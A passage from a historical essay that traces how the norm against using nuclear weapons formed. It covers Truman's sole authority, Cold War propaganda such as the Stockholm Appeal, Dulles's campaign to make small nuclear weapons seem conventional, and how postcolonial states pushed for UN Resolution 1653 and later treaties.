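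Wellerstein's website for the book calls Truman's decision and misunderstanding "the major reason" that nobody has used atomic bombs since the Second World War. In his own summary, he calls Truman's feelings "a major factor", which is easier to defend.

The evidence about what Truman knew is suggestive but thin. Publishers Weekly's *The Most Awful Responsibility* cites two of the better pieces: Stimson's notes on his briefings never mention telling Truman that civilians would die, and a sample announcement given to Truman called the target "Nagasaki Naval Base". In an interview with Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, Wellerstein says he has seen no contemporaneous evidence that Truman even saw the final order for the attacks. He also concedes that the records are incomplete and says he tries to mark where he makes interpretive leaps.

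Other documents fit his reading less well. According to Stimson's diary, Truman agreed to spare Kyoto on strategic grounds, because destroying it might turn the Japanese towards the Russians after the war. On 6 August Truman publicly threatened Japan with "a rain of ruin from the air". Tannenwald takes this to imply more atomic bombs, so Truman probably expected others at some point, even if not within three days. In notes for a speech that December, he wrote that a quarter of a million young Americans had been "worth a couple of Japanese cities", and that he still thought so.

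The same notes describe the bomb as a force for "the wholesale slaughter of human beings". Truman's horror is much better documented than his mistaking Hiroshima for a military base, and the case for presidents depends only on the horror. Tannenwald, for instance, writes that he ordered the halt after receiving reports and photographs of what the bombs had done, and does not assume that he had made this mistake.

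Reviewers have been more doubtful that Truman's feelings explain eighty years of non-use. The historian Eric Ross, in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, admires the book but thinks Wellerstein should have traced Truman's influence through later administrations. Apart from a brief mention of Eisenhower, the book's account ends when Truman leaves office, which leaves a large gap in an explanation of why nobody used the bomb afterwards.

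John Lauder, a former CIA official, is more willing to credit Truman with setting non-use as the norm. But in *The Burden of the Bomb*, Lauder also says that Truman made the smallest decision he could at each stage, and that bureaucratic momentum and fear of the Soviet Union then led to outcomes he had not wanted. Lauder compares this with a well-known article, subtitled "How to Decide without Actually Choosing", by the political scientist Warner Schilling on how Truman came to build the hydrogen bomb.

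Lauder's point may help explain why sole authority mattered so much. In the summer of 1945, two atomic attacks went ahead without Truman having to act. After 10 August, an attack required his order, so none would happen if he did nothing. His habit of putting off hard choices therefore kept the bombs in storage, though it also let the arsenal grow.

In *Truman, The Bomb and Free Will* (Horgan 2026), Wellerstein told his colleague Horgan that the United States might have used nuclear weapons in Korea under another president. Nobody can test that, but Tannenwald makes a similar guess about what would have happened if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, which suggests that Wellerstein's view isn't just due to a biographer's fondness for his subject.

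### Officials below the president

The category of "weapons of mass destruction", one of the most useful contributions to the norm, arose partly by accident. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran America's wartime research office, drafted a joint statement for the United States, Britain and Canada. It called for a UN commission to work towards eliminating atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". The General Assembly used the same words in its first resolution two months later. In August 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic explosives, radioactive weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with comparable effects.

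Bush wrote in his memoirs that he mainly had biological weapons in mind. But the phrase put the bomb in the same class as poison gas, which governments had formally banned before the war. The 1948 definition also covered atomic weapons of every size, including small bombs for use against troops. When Dulles argued in 1957 that the newest weapons need not cause vast destruction, he was, as Tannenwald puts it, trying to get small nuclear weapons out of this category. The category may have made his case harder to argue.

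Other officials had no moral objection to nuclear weapons as such but still advised against using them. Pauly (2010) argues in *Containing the Atom* that Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, was one of them. In a November 1950 memo on the Korean War, Nitze judged that an atomic attack on purely military targets could be effective and kill few civilians, but he advised against it because of the "world-wide repercussions" and the moral disadvantage to a country fighting on behalf of the United Nations. He was also the main author of NSC-68, a 1950 strategy paper. Many people still regard it as needlessly warlike, but Pauly credits it with helping to discredit the idea of a preventive nuclear war. In the late 1950s, Nitze called it "asinine" to think of defending Taiwan with nuclear weapons.

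Pauly concludes that hawks like Nitze helped build a tradition of non-use, which he distinguishes from a taboo. A tradition makes leaders hesitate because of precedent and reputation, but they can still weigh it against other considerations. The distinction fits Nitze well, but his influence on others is harder to show. He was out of government when he made the remark about Taiwan, so it is much better evidence of how a hawk was thinking than of why Eisenhower held back.

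Officials had more visible effects after John F. Kennedy became president in 1961. His administration wanted stronger conventional forces, so that a president facing a Soviet attack would have an option other than defeat or nuclear war. This made restraint easier, whatever anyone thought about its morality. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, also had strong personal objections to using nuclear weapons. Rusk later wrote that if the United States had used them, it "would have worn the mark of Cain for generations to come".

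According to Tannenwald, both men indicated that they would never advise a president to use nuclear weapons first, although NATO's strategy still depended on threatening to do so. They blocked the development of small nuclear weapons and introduced electronic locks to prevent unauthorized use. The war plans changed much less. A briefing document held by the National Security Archive shows that the options in the US nuclear war plan still involved enormous attacks, even though the administration was looking for alternatives to massive retaliation.

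Some officials defended the line between nuclear and conventional explosives even for peaceful uses. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to use nuclear explosions in industry. During negotiations on the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1965–68, the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argued for treating every nuclear explosion as a weapon. The United States gave up the industrial programme in 1974, partly because of doubts about its feasibility and environmental effects. The economist Thomas Schelling thought the decisive objection was that peaceful explosions would get the world used to nuclear explosions in general. The episode also illustrates a risk of relying on institutions, since the commission Truman had trusted to keep the bomb special was trying to make nuclear explosions ordinary twenty years later.

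### What Truman left to his successors

Truman also did much to make nuclear war possible. He began an immense build-up of the arsenal and made nuclear weapons central to American defence strategy. He approved the hydrogen bomb, while remarking to a colleague that it was "not an easy thing" to order a weapon that would kill ten million people. During the Korean War he sent nuclear components to Guam as a signal to China and the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*. In 1951 he gave up part of his policy on custody and let the military have a small number of bombs. Wellerstein interprets this as an unspoken bargain, because Truman needed the military's support to dismiss General Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander in Korea.

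Eisenhower moved faster in the same direction. He handed over more of the weapons and tried to have small ones accepted as ordinary munitions. In December 1954, NATO officially adopted a policy of using nuclear weapons first against a conventional attack. Tannenwald regards Eisenhower's 1953 policy as a formal version of Truman's policy in practice, so the two presidents' official policies differed less than their private views.

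Sole authority lasted longer than civilian custody, but with exceptions. The National Security Archive's *Nuclear Vault Project Postings* include Eisenhower's instructions of 1959–60, which authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes further instructions for a war in which the president had died or disappeared. These provided for attacking the Soviet Union and China together, even if the original attack was conventional or accidental, until President Johnson changed them in 1968 to allow a more limited response. On the book's website, Wellerstein quotes the historian Michael Gordin's view that Truman checked the military's encroachments on the bomb more forcefully than any later president. Gordin means this as praise, but it also implies that Truman's rules depended heavily on who applied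 them.

Sole authority over nuclear weapons is a particularly unreliable way to pass on restraint. Wellerstein writes, in a passage quoted by Lauder, that Truman wanted "the power to make sure they were not used again". His successors received the same power without having to share his purpose, and the rule would also make it easier for a president who wanted to use the bomb to do so.

Another difficulty is that a norm is a shared belief, and Truman mostly kept his to himself. He did little to make the bomb seem ordinary, and the public could see that civilians controlled it. But he defended the attacks on Japan as having saved American lives, and he made his most forceful objections in classified meetings. NSC-30 warned that it would be dangerous for the Soviet Union to suspect such objections. When Eisenhower and Dulles complained about the taboo, they blamed public and allied opinion and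 did not mention Truman's moral objections.

They did inherit a precedent of non-use from Truman. By 1953 the United States had gone more than seven years, including most of the Korean War, without using the bomb again, and this precedent worried the new Joint Chiefs. Truman probably deserves a large share of the credit. He held back in the years when the stigma was weakest and when, for most of that time, the Soviet Union could not have retaliated in kind. Another atomic attack in those years might have made the bomb an ordinary weapon.

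The office may have helped to reproduce his reluctance. History News Network's *Cold War U.S. Commanders-in-Chief Repeatedly Expressed Aversion to Going Nuclear* reports that presidents from Truman onwards treated nuclear weapons as an entirely different category. Each of them knew that he would have to give the order and take the blame, which could make anyone cautious. But the same documents point to powerful social norms as well as military considerations, and those norms came from outside the office. In 1972 Nixon talked to his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, about using a nuclear weapon on North Vietnam. Tannenwald thinks that he was bluffing and that neither man personally shared the taboo, though both knew that too many other people did for them to ignore it.

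## Propaganda by both superpowers

Eisenhower and Dulles blamed the taboo on public opinion at home and abroad, which the Soviet Union had been trying to shape for years. It called for a ban on nuclear weapons while building its own. From 1953 the United States tried to get small nuclear weapons accepted as ordinary weapons. Both governments argued about morality because of what they stood to gain, which is what Tannenwald means by normative power politics. Such a campaign can create a norm even if nobody running it is sincere, as long as enough of the audience comes to believe the argument.

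### What the Soviet Union stood to gain

Western governments relied on nuclear weapons to make up for the size of the Soviet army, so a ban would have removed the West's main advantage and left the Soviet Union's in place. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, made this point on 13 June 1957, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 326th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). He said that most of the world thought nuclear weapons were indiscriminate, and that the Soviets "naturally encourage this illusion". If this belief led to a ban, he said, the United States might be unable to respond to a local communist attack.

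The Soviet Union also stood to gain from a narrower rule against using nuclear weapons first. It had tested its first atomic bomb only in August 1949, and the United States was still far ahead a year later. The Soviet Union had the larger army and so had less need to start a nuclear war, whereas NATO came to plan on using nuclear weapons first if that army attacked. A rule against first use would have made NATO's plan a crime while leaving the Soviet Union free to build bombs, retaliate with them or invade with tanks.

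At the United Nations, Soviet diplomats regularly proposed banning the use of nuclear weapons as the first step towards general disarmament. The United States and its allies insisted on an inspection system before anyone disarmed. The Soviet Union also wanted all five permanent members of the Security Council to cut their conventional forces by about a third, which would have preserved its lead, while the Western powers wanted cuts that reduced it. Andrew Bone, in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, observes that each bloc's position reflected its military strengths and weaknesses.

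Western governments also had a respectable reason to refuse the Soviet proposal. Nobody could have checked whether a state was keeping a promise not to use its bombs, or stopped it from making new ones once a war had begun. Bertrand Russell, later one of the best-known campaigners against the bomb, rejected the proposal in the mid-1950s partly for this reason.

### The Stockholm Appeal

The peace movement that carried the Soviet argument to the public began in 1948 with a meeting of intellectuals in Wroclaw, Poland. Its organizers worked under the Cominform, the body through which Moscow coordinated Europe's communist parties. The movement's permanent committee became the World Peace Council in November 1950. Its president was Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist and a member of the French Communist Party. Dobrenko (2016) argues in *Conspiracy of peace* that the Soviet government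 pursued the project more because of international politics than because of opinion at home.

In March 1950 the committee met in Stockholm and issued an appeal of a few sentences, reprinted in Progressive Geographies' *The Stockholm Appeal against Atomic weapons*. The committee demanded that atomic weapons be outlawed as "instruments of intimidation and mass murder of peoples", with strict international control to enforce the ban. It also declared that any government that used them first, against any country, would be committing a crime against humanity and should be treated as a war criminal. This was very close to what Tannenwald later called the nuclear taboo, since it condemned first use in all circumstances and with a bomb of any size. The drafters left out anti-capitalist language so people who disliked communism could sign the appeal too.

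Sources differ on how many people signed the Stockholm Appeal. Marx Memorial Library's *The Threat of Nuclear War and the Stockholm Appeal* gives 273,470,566, while Tannenwald gives 500 million. The figures probably differ mostly because they come from different dates. According to Poster Plakat's *Every signature on this petition for a peace accord* (1951), the organizers published the lower figure in August 1950. Forster (2018) found in *Bellicose peace* that the World Peace Council announced 500,049,217 signatures in November. China alone reported more than 100 million new signatures between September and November, and its total of 225 million made up 45 per cent of the final count.

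Neither figure shows how many people freely agreed with the text. The entire adult population of the Soviet Union reportedly signed, and *Peoples of the USSR stand up for peace* (1951), an article in the government newspaper Izvestia, declared that the Soviet peoples had done so "unanimously". The Soviet Peace Committee, which ran the campaign there, depended on the Communist Party, and the movement's secretary-general had reported in April 1950 that workers were signing in all Soviet factories. In Poland, members of local committees called at every flat and farmhouse in groups of two or three, and few people can have felt free to refuse them. The Institute of National Remembrance's *Warsaw event of the communists of the world* puts the result at 18 million signatures in two months, from almost every adult in the country.

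The Chinese campaign is better documented. In May 1950 the party's Central Committee set a target of 30 million signatures and forbade forcing people to sign. A newspaper report translated in the CIA's *Partisans of Peace Movement Claim 10 Million Signatures in China* gives the count as of 20 June. In August, after the Korean War had begun, the committee raised the target to 200 million and gave each region a quota. *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, ran a stall on a Beijing shopping street, where people queued to sign a long red cloth while loudspeakers broadcast propaganda. The paper also accepted signatures by post and let illiterate people sign through someone else. Forster found no sign that anyone checked for duplicate signatures, and some people signed twice. In September, with the count at about 119 million and the deadline approaching, the Central Committee stopped asking for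 a conscientious campaign and pressed local officials to meet their quotas.

The Chinese leadership called for peace but told its propagandists to oppose only "aggressive war", a category that excluded its own plans to take Taiwan. In October 1950, the month Chinese troops entered Korea, it merged the national peace committee with the committee for resisting America there.

Even so, many people who signed seem to have meant it, though not always in the way the party intended. In one Shanghai district, officials collected residents' comments along with 6,003 signatures. Some residents said they were afraid of the atomic bomb. One said, "We oppose any war", and another thought that following Mao and the Soviet Union was no better than following Chiang Kai-shek and America. Some recruits had to be corrected before they collected signatures, because they thought the problem was that China didn't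 have an atomic bomb.

The best evidence that the message appealed to people comes from countries where communists could not compel anyone to sign. The Appeal collected more than a million signatures in Britain, even though the Communist Party there was small, and it also did well in France and Italy, where the party was much stronger. *The Partisans of Peace in Lebanon and Syria* (Kirasirova, 2024) reports estimates of up to 300,000 signatures in Lebanon and Syria, including that of Pierre Gemayel, leader of Lebanon's right-wing Kataeb Party. It cites the historian Rami Ginat's finding that most of the Syrians who signed knew about the Soviet connection. They signed anyway, partly because Western attacks on the Appeal as propaganda struck them as hypocritical. They had recently lived under French rule and had reason to distrust the West's account of who threatened peace.

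### The American campaign to make the bomb ordinary

American officials wanted the atomic bomb to seem ordinary well before Eisenhower took office. In June 1946 the *New Yorker* reported that the army, worried about radiation's image, felt obliged to prove that the new bombs deserved the same respect as rockets, mines and sixteen-inch shells. Truman did little to support this effort, but Eisenhower's administration made it policy. By the spring of 1953 the State Department saw a need to "reduce the moral stigma" on atomic weapons.

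The administration's motives were as self-interested as Moscow's. It expected small nuclear weapons to be cheaper than large armies, and it wanted enemies to believe it would use them. Tannenwald divides the policy into a military half and a public half. The military half began in October 1953 with a strategy paper, NSC 162/2, under which planners were to treat nuclear weapons as being as available as other munitions. By 1960 all the armed services had included nuclear weapons in their plans, and the United States had moved large numbers of small ones to Europe.

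Dulles led the public half of the American effort. He wanted to break down what he called the "false distinction" between nuclear and conventional weapons. In December 1954, during a crisis over islands held by the Chinese Nationalists, he told reporters that the United States would gradually come to use atomic weapons "as conventional weapons for tactical purposes". He argued that armies could cause massive destruction with many kinds of weapon, as the Allied bombing of German cities had shown, and that atomic weapons merely had more destructive power. In 1955 the US government issued its first formal defence of the legality of using them.

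Dulles may have been speaking partly to Beijing and Moscow, since a threat to use small nuclear weapons is more credible if the person making it considers them normal. But Tannenwald finds overwhelming evidence that a primary aim was to counter revulsion among Americans and allied publics. Radiation was the main obstacle, so the government withheld information about fallout, and Dulles promised cleaner weapons in his 1957 article.

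By May 1957 even the administration was divided. That month the National Security Council considered a draft policy that would "place main, but not sole, reliance on nuclear weapons" and consider them conventional "from a military point of view". The State Department's representative on the drafting board objected that American strategy for small wars must not frighten threatened countries into refusing help, or "prejudice our moral leadership in the world" by appearing to commit the United States to undue force. At the same meeting, Dulles warned how the world would see the United States if it used nuclear weapons in a local war. Dulles had led the campaign, and his warning was an admission that four years of persuasion had not worked.

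Eisenhower was blunter, telling Dulles in 1958 that perhaps two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed the course they had been following. That August, when advisers brought him enthusiastic reports of weapons tests, he replied that world opinion had more power than the new bombs to dictate American policy.

Eisenhower's figures referred to "massive retaliation", the threat to answer aggression with an overwhelming nuclear attack, and of these remarks only Dulles's 1957 statement was directly about small weapons in local wars. Dulles also had strategic doubts. In a conversation recorded in a document held by the National Security Archive, he worried that a nuclear exchange could make the whole Northern Hemisphere uninhabitable, and that allies no longer believed the United States would start one. Still, neither man shared the moral objection to nuclear weapons, and neither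 had any reason to exaggerate its strength in private. The planning assumption that nuclear weapons were conventional survived until Eisenhower left office because his officials could not agree to remove it, though the effort to persuade the public had plainly failed by then.

### Why only one campaign spread

The Soviet message, "ban the bomb", was simpler. Anyone could understand it and tell whether a government had obeyed it. To accept Dulles's argument, people had to believe that some nuclear weapons were acceptable and others were not, depending on their size, design and target. They also had to trust the government that owned the weapons to explain the difference, while it was testing hydrogen bombs whose fallout it could not control. Dulles's comparison with the bombing of German cities may have weakened his argument by making people think of burning cities.

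The two campaigns also required different sacrifices. People outside the communist bloc gave up very little by signing the Stockholm Appeal, unless their employers or governments punished them for it. For many West Europeans, accepting small nuclear weapons as normal meant accepting that armies might fight a nuclear war in their own countries. Even the military benefit was uncertain. In June 1957 Eisenhower doubted that atomic weapons could blow up concrete pillboxes, and Admiral Radford, who had been confident that the world would accept the weapons, agreed and suggested napalm.

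The timing also favours the Soviet campaign as an explanation for the taboo. Eisenhower and Dulles first complained about a taboo three years after the Stockholm Appeal and a year before the fallout from Bravo. The Appeal had also reached a mass public, which the scientists' early warnings had not. It is harder to show that the Appeal changed anyone's mind, because Soviet organizers were telling people that a frightening weapon was wicked, and many signers must have thought so already. Strauss, who had every reason to blame Moscow, claimed only that the Soviets encouraged this view of the bomb, not that they had created it. American polls turned against first use only in the mid-1950s, after Bravo. Soviet propaganda probably helped to spread and organize an existing fear, and gave it a clear rule.

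### How the disarmament talks trapped both sides

Rhetorical entrapment happens when a government professes a principle insincerely and then finds that publicly abandoning it would be damaging. Tannenwald sees an element of this in the disarmament talks. The UN General Assembly made the elimination of atomic weapons an official aim in January 1946, and neither superpower wanted the blame for giving up on it. Both therefore kept sending delegations to the talks while they built more bombs. The delegations had to propose something, and they could make generous-sounding offers because they expected the other side to refuse. The United Nations set up a new Disarmament Commission in 1952 to end the deadlock, but the talks remained largely a ritual in which each side looked for a propaganda advantage.

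By talking year after year about abolishing nuclear weapons, both superpowers unintentionally told the world that these weapons were different from artillery and enabled protesters and governments without nuclear weapons to hold them to what they had said. This was especially awkward for the United States, which was telling the United Nations that the world should get rid of atomic weapons under proper inspection while Dulles was telling allies that the small ones were conventional. If he had won his argument, the disarmament talks would have made little sense, but leaving them would have helped the Soviet Union win over the audience he was trying to persuade.

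Entrapment by their own propaganda limited what governments could say much more than what they could build. Arsenals grew throughout the talks, and the Soviet Union broke the testing moratorium in 1961 despite more than a decade of speeches about peace. Its later promises are a better test of whether propaganda restrained it. From about 1977 it campaigned for both sides to renounce first use, and in 1982 it made the promise unilaterally. During its long war in Afghanistan, it behaved as though it had no nuclear weapons. Tannenwald notes that even a nuclear threat there would have clashed with the Soviet campaign. But Russia formally dropped the promise in 1993, probably because its conventional forces had become too weak to give it the military advantage that had made the promise attractive. Entrapment was likely stronger in the United States, where voters, allies and newspapers could punish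 a government for contradicting itself.

### Did Soviet sponsorship do more harm than good?

In the West, Soviet support may have set back the cause it was meant to promote. The US government dismissed the Appeal as "a propaganda trick", and the French government removed Joliot-Curie from its atomic energy commission shortly afterwards. Independent campaigners avoided communists for fear of looking like their agents, and Bone thinks this effort could crowd out all their other aims. The communists made cooperation harder by calling pacifists defeatist and calling supporters of world government stooges of American imperialism. In Britain in the early 1950s, only a small fringe of pacifists seriously resisted the country's nuclear weapons programme.

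The association put off even people who feared nuclear war, such as Russell. He refused to endorse the World Peace Council's second appeal, launched in 1955, which called for the destruction of all nuclear stocks. In December 1955 he wrote privately that renouncing nuclear weapons would be "a very important military gain to the Russians". He objected to nuclear war because nobody could win it. He did not think the bomb more wicked than earlier weapons, since war had always been "as wicked as people knew how to make it". The movement revived in Britain and America only when groups such as SANE and CND appeared, which critics could not easily dismiss as pro-Soviet. If suspicion of communists delayed those groups, the Soviet campaign may have delayed the norm by several years in the countries whose restraint mattered most.

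Western governments could discredit the World Peace Council, but that did not answer its accusation. Once a petition had called first use a crime, a government that planned on first use had to explain why it wasn't one. American officials spent much of the 1950s trying to do so. In April 1954 the State Department's planners wrote a study on how to reply to the latest Soviet proposal on atomic weapons, and the legal defence of 1955 and Dulles's article of 1957 addressed the same charge. Protest over fallout had made an answer more urgent by then, so the pressure did not come only from the Soviet Union. But the State Department was already worried about the moral stigma in the spring of 1953, when the charge was coming mainly from Moscow and its allies.

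Soviet sponsorship harmed the Stockholm Appeal mostly in the West. In Syria and Lebanon it didn't discredit the Appeal, and American objections may even have helped it. Opinion in newly independent countries had little influence on NATO's war plans in 1950, but many more such countries would soon join the United Nations.

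## The case for postcolonial and other non-nuclear states

The best case for the postcolonial states is that they turned widespread opposition to the bomb into an international standard, over the objections of the United States, Britain and France. Scientists, protesters and communist parties had condemned the bomb for years, but none could speak for most of the world's governments. Sixteen African countries joined the United Nations in 1960. In November 1961 the General Assembly declared for the first time that any state using nuclear weapons would be committing a crime against mankind, and every African member except South Africa voted in favour.

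The taboo on using nuclear weapons already troubled Eisenhower and Dulles when colonial powers still ruled most of Africa, so postcolonial states did not start it. But they had a large share of the votes at the United Nations by the time it took hold in the 1960s.

### Bandung and the Sahara

In April 1954, a month after the Bravo explosion, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, told parliament that the nuclear powers should stop testing at once, without waiting for a wider agreement on disarmament. India took his proposal for a "standstill" to the United Nations.

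A year later, 29 Asian and African governments met at Bandung in Indonesia. Betre and Mian (2025), in *The Strength of Our Weakness*, calculate that these governments represented 1.5 billion people, more than half the world's population. The danger of nuclear war seemed close. Less than a month earlier, the *New York Times* had reported that the Eisenhower administration was willing to use atomic weapons against China, even in a limited war.

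Sir John Kotelawala, the prime minister of Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), told the conference that unarmed countries had something the great powers lacked, "the strength of our weakness". He argued that because they threatened nobody, they could mediate in a conflict that might leave the world "infected with atomic radiation for generations yet unborn". In their final communiqué, the governments called it "imperative" to prohibit the production, testing and use of nuclear weapons, and said they had a duty to appeal to world opinion to bring this about.

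None of the 29 states at Bandung had a nuclear weapon, so they gave up nothing by issuing the communiqué. But it was harder to dismiss than the Stockholm Appeal, because American allies such as Turkey and the Philippines had agreed to it alongside communist China. Bandung's effect on Washington is difficult to separate from the effect of foreign opinion in general. When Eisenhower guessed in 1958 that two-thirds of the world opposed massive retaliation, he must have been counting most of the countries at Bandung.

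French plans to test a bomb in the Algerian Sahara gave African governments a more immediate grievance. In November 1959 the UN General Assembly asked France not to conduct the test. The next month an international team of protesters, including the American civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin, set out from Ghana for the test site with Ghanaian support, but the authorities in French-ruled Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) stopped them. France exploded the bomb in February 1960, and Ghana froze French assets in response. At the General Assembly's *1063rd Plenary Meeting* (1961), Ghana's delegate, Alex Quaison-Sackey, recalled protests in every African capital.

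African governments objected to where France tested its nuclear weapons as well as to the fallout. At the *1191st Meeting* (1961) of the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, Guinea's delegate said that nobody had consulted the African people. He added that France's unwillingness to test on its own territory showed that Africans had good reason to protest. Other delegates argued that a continent without nuclear weapons could not defend itself. Tunisia's delegate replied that nobody had mentioned Africans' right of self-defence when many of them were victims of colonial aggression.

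Race was also part of the argument. Sukarno, Indonesia's president, had opened Bandung by calling it "the first intercontinental conference of colored peoples". The only cities attacked with nuclear weapons were Asian, and in 1955 the next target looked likely to be Chinese. In *The Global South's challenge to nuclear colonialism*, Hennaoui extends the argument to raw materials, since the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb came from the Congo, then a Belgian colony. Nuclear testing only partly fits the pattern. Britain and France never exploded a nuclear weapon at home, but the Soviet Union tested within its own borders, and the United States held most of its tests in Nevada, though its largest were in the Pacific.

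The argument about empire gave these governments a right to be heard on nuclear weapons. Ghana had little to contribute on the balance between two military blocs, but it had as much right as anyone to speak about whose land would be contaminated and who would be consulted.

On 24 November 1961 a UN General Assembly resolution called on all states to stop nuclear tests in Africa, keep nuclear weapons off the continent, and respect it as a "denuclearized zone". Nobody voted against it, but 44 states abstained, including the United States, Britain, France and ten African countries that France had recently ruled. The delegate of Upper Volta, one of the ten, said that African heads of state should agree on a position first, and denied that his government was trying to protect anyone. France went on testing underground in Algeria until 1966, more than three years after Algerian independence, and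 then moved its tests to Polynesia.

### Resolution 1653

The same day, the Assembly voted on a resolution declaring the use of nuclear weapons a crime. Ethiopia's delegate, Gebre-Egzy, said his minister of state for foreign affairs had thought of the resolution three years earlier. The United Nations' *Continuation of suspension of nuclear and thermo-nuclear tests* (1961) lists eleven other sponsors: Ceylon, Ghana, Guinea, Indonesia, Liberia, Libya, Nigeria, Somalia, Sudan, Togo and Tunisia.

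Gebre-Egzy also said that the idea "grew out of our experience". He probably meant poison gas, which Italian aircraft had used against Ethiopians in 1935–36 in violation of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The sponsors cited that protocol as a precedent. Canada's delegate objected that states had broken every past declaration against a particular weapon in wartime, and Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia was an example.

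In resolution 1653, the UN General Assembly declared that using nuclear weapons violates the UN Charter, that it is contrary to international law because the suffering it causes is indiscriminate, and that it is a war "against mankind in general". It also declared that any state using them commits "a crime against mankind and civilization". The resolution made no exception for retaliation, so it went further than the Stockholm Appeal and the nuclear taboo, which condemn only first use.

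The statement about mankind in general was the most original of the four. The reason given was that "the peoples of the world not involved in such a war" would suffer too. Self-defence normally gives a state the right to harm an attacker, but it does not extend to harming a third country that has attacked nobody and had no say in the war. Since fallout from a nuclear war would reach such countries, even a state fighting a just war would wrong them by using nuclear weapons.

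Arthur Dean, the American delegate, argued against the plan for a nuclear-free Africa. He said a declaration could not isolate Africa from nuclear war, because fallout is "whirled about by the winds" and may come down on any continent. But if he was right about fallout, Africans had even more reason to object to nuclear wars fought elsewhere.

The argument is weaker against the use of a single small weapon, which might send very little fallout to anyone else if it were used against a ship in mid-ocean. Conventional wars also hurt neutral countries by cutting off their food and trade. The suffering of bystanders is therefore a good reason to condemn a large nuclear war, but it does not by itself justify the resolution's ban on every use.

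Governments accepted this argument more readily than the rest. When the Assembly voted on the four statements separately, the one about uninvolved peoples passed by the widest margin, 63 votes to 12, and the statement that users of nuclear weapons would be criminals passed by the narrowest, 52 to 20. The whole resolution then passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions.

African states cast 27 of the 55 votes in favour. The Soviet Union, which was courting these states, cast about ten together with its allies. Without those ten or so votes, the resolution would still have passed by more than two to one. Japan voted for it despite its alliance with the United States. All ten of the former French territories that had just abstained in the vote on nuclear testing in Africa also voted for it. The United States, Britain, France and most of their NATO allies voted against, and most of Latin America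 abstained.

Dean called the votes in favour "wasted". He said the resolution provided no safeguards against a Soviet attack, and that the Charter allows self-defence without naming permitted weapons. In his view, the Assembly was trying to rewrite the Charter without the power to do so. Joseph Godber, the British delegate, said states with nuclear weapons "will use them in self-defence", and that Nikita Khrushchev agreed. Two months earlier Khrushchev had told an American journalist that a side losing a war "would undoubtedly use its nuclear bombs". The Soviet Union therefore voted for a rule that its leader expected nuclear-armed states to break.

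Gebre-Egzy thought even the opponents had accepted the resolution, because "they could not say they wanted to use atomic weapons". This was an exaggeration, since Godber had just said in what circumstances states would use them. But it did reflect a change in how Western officials talked about these weapons. In 1954 Dulles had said openly that atomic weapons would become conventional. In this debate, Western delegates said they shared the sponsors' aims and disagreed only about the method, and none of them argued that small nuclear weapons were ordinary weapons. Spain's delegate said he had abstained in committee partly because it is difficult to say "no" to "noble and generous words".

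The resolution cannot have caused this change, because Western delegates were already arguing this way before it passed. President Kennedy's officials also had their own reasons for wanting to rely less on nuclear weapons. The resolution is better evidence that by 1961 governments could no longer easily defend nuclear weapons in public as normal. The new UN members helped bring this about by forcing other governments to argue the point and then vote.

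Western governments could still reduce support for the text. It had passed in committee ten days earlier by 60 votes to 16, but Canada and Spain then moved from abstaining to voting against, and Thailand from voting in favour to abstaining. All three cited the planned resumption of talks between the nuclear powers. In 1962 eighteen states, now including India, sponsored a follow-up, the United Nations' *Question of convening a conference for the purpose of signing a convention* (1962). They wanted a binding treaty against nuclear use, but the conference never met.

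### From a declaration to treaties

Resolution 1653 did not legally bind any state, because the Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters. Non-nuclear states have since tried several ways to get a legally binding commitment.

Non-nuclear states first succeeded in creating a nuclear-free zone in Latin America. In the 1961 debate, Nigeria's delegate had said he would be very happy if Latin American countries proposed a zone of their own. The Cuban missile crisis the following year gave them a much stronger reason to do so. Under the Treaty of Tlatelolco, signed in Mexico City in 1967, Latin American countries agreed not to make, test, acquire or host nuclear weapons. A protocol to the treaty commits the nuclear powers not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had ratified the protocol by 1979.

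The five nuclear powers' binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against members of the Latin American treaty is the most that non-nuclear states have obtained from all five on nuclear use. Several of the five reserved the right to reconsider if a member attacked another state with a nuclear power's help. They also gave up little by making the promise, because none of them had much military reason to use nuclear weapons in Latin America. Africa did not get a similar treaty until 1996, thirty years after the last French test there, and the United States has signed but not ratified the matching promise.

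The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 gave non-nuclear states a different kind of commitment. According to the United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters*, an eighteen-nation committee in Geneva spent much of 1967 on the draft. Eight of the committee's members belonged to neither military bloc. Hennaoui writes that countries in the global South had no role in shaping the nuclear order under this treaty. Betre and Mian disagree, citing the treaty's standard negotiating history, which credits pressure from non-aligned countries for Article VI, the disarmament clause. These countries could insist on the clause because the treaty would achieve little unless they agreed to forgo nuclear weapons.

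Article VI of the Nonproliferation Treaty requires every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline and does not mention use. In February 2026 the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired without a successor. This left the two countries without binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (nuclear-news, 2026). This year's Nonproliferation Treaty review conference was the third in a row to end without consensus. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found the treaty's members still divided over disarmament.

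After the Cold War, the non-aligned states turned to the International Court of Justice. In 1993 they persuaded the World Health Organization to ask the court for an opinion on the use of nuclear weapons, but American, British and French opposition kept a broader request from reaching a vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly made that request on 15 December 1994, asking whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was "in any circumstance permitted" (resolution cited in International Court of Justice, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 1994).

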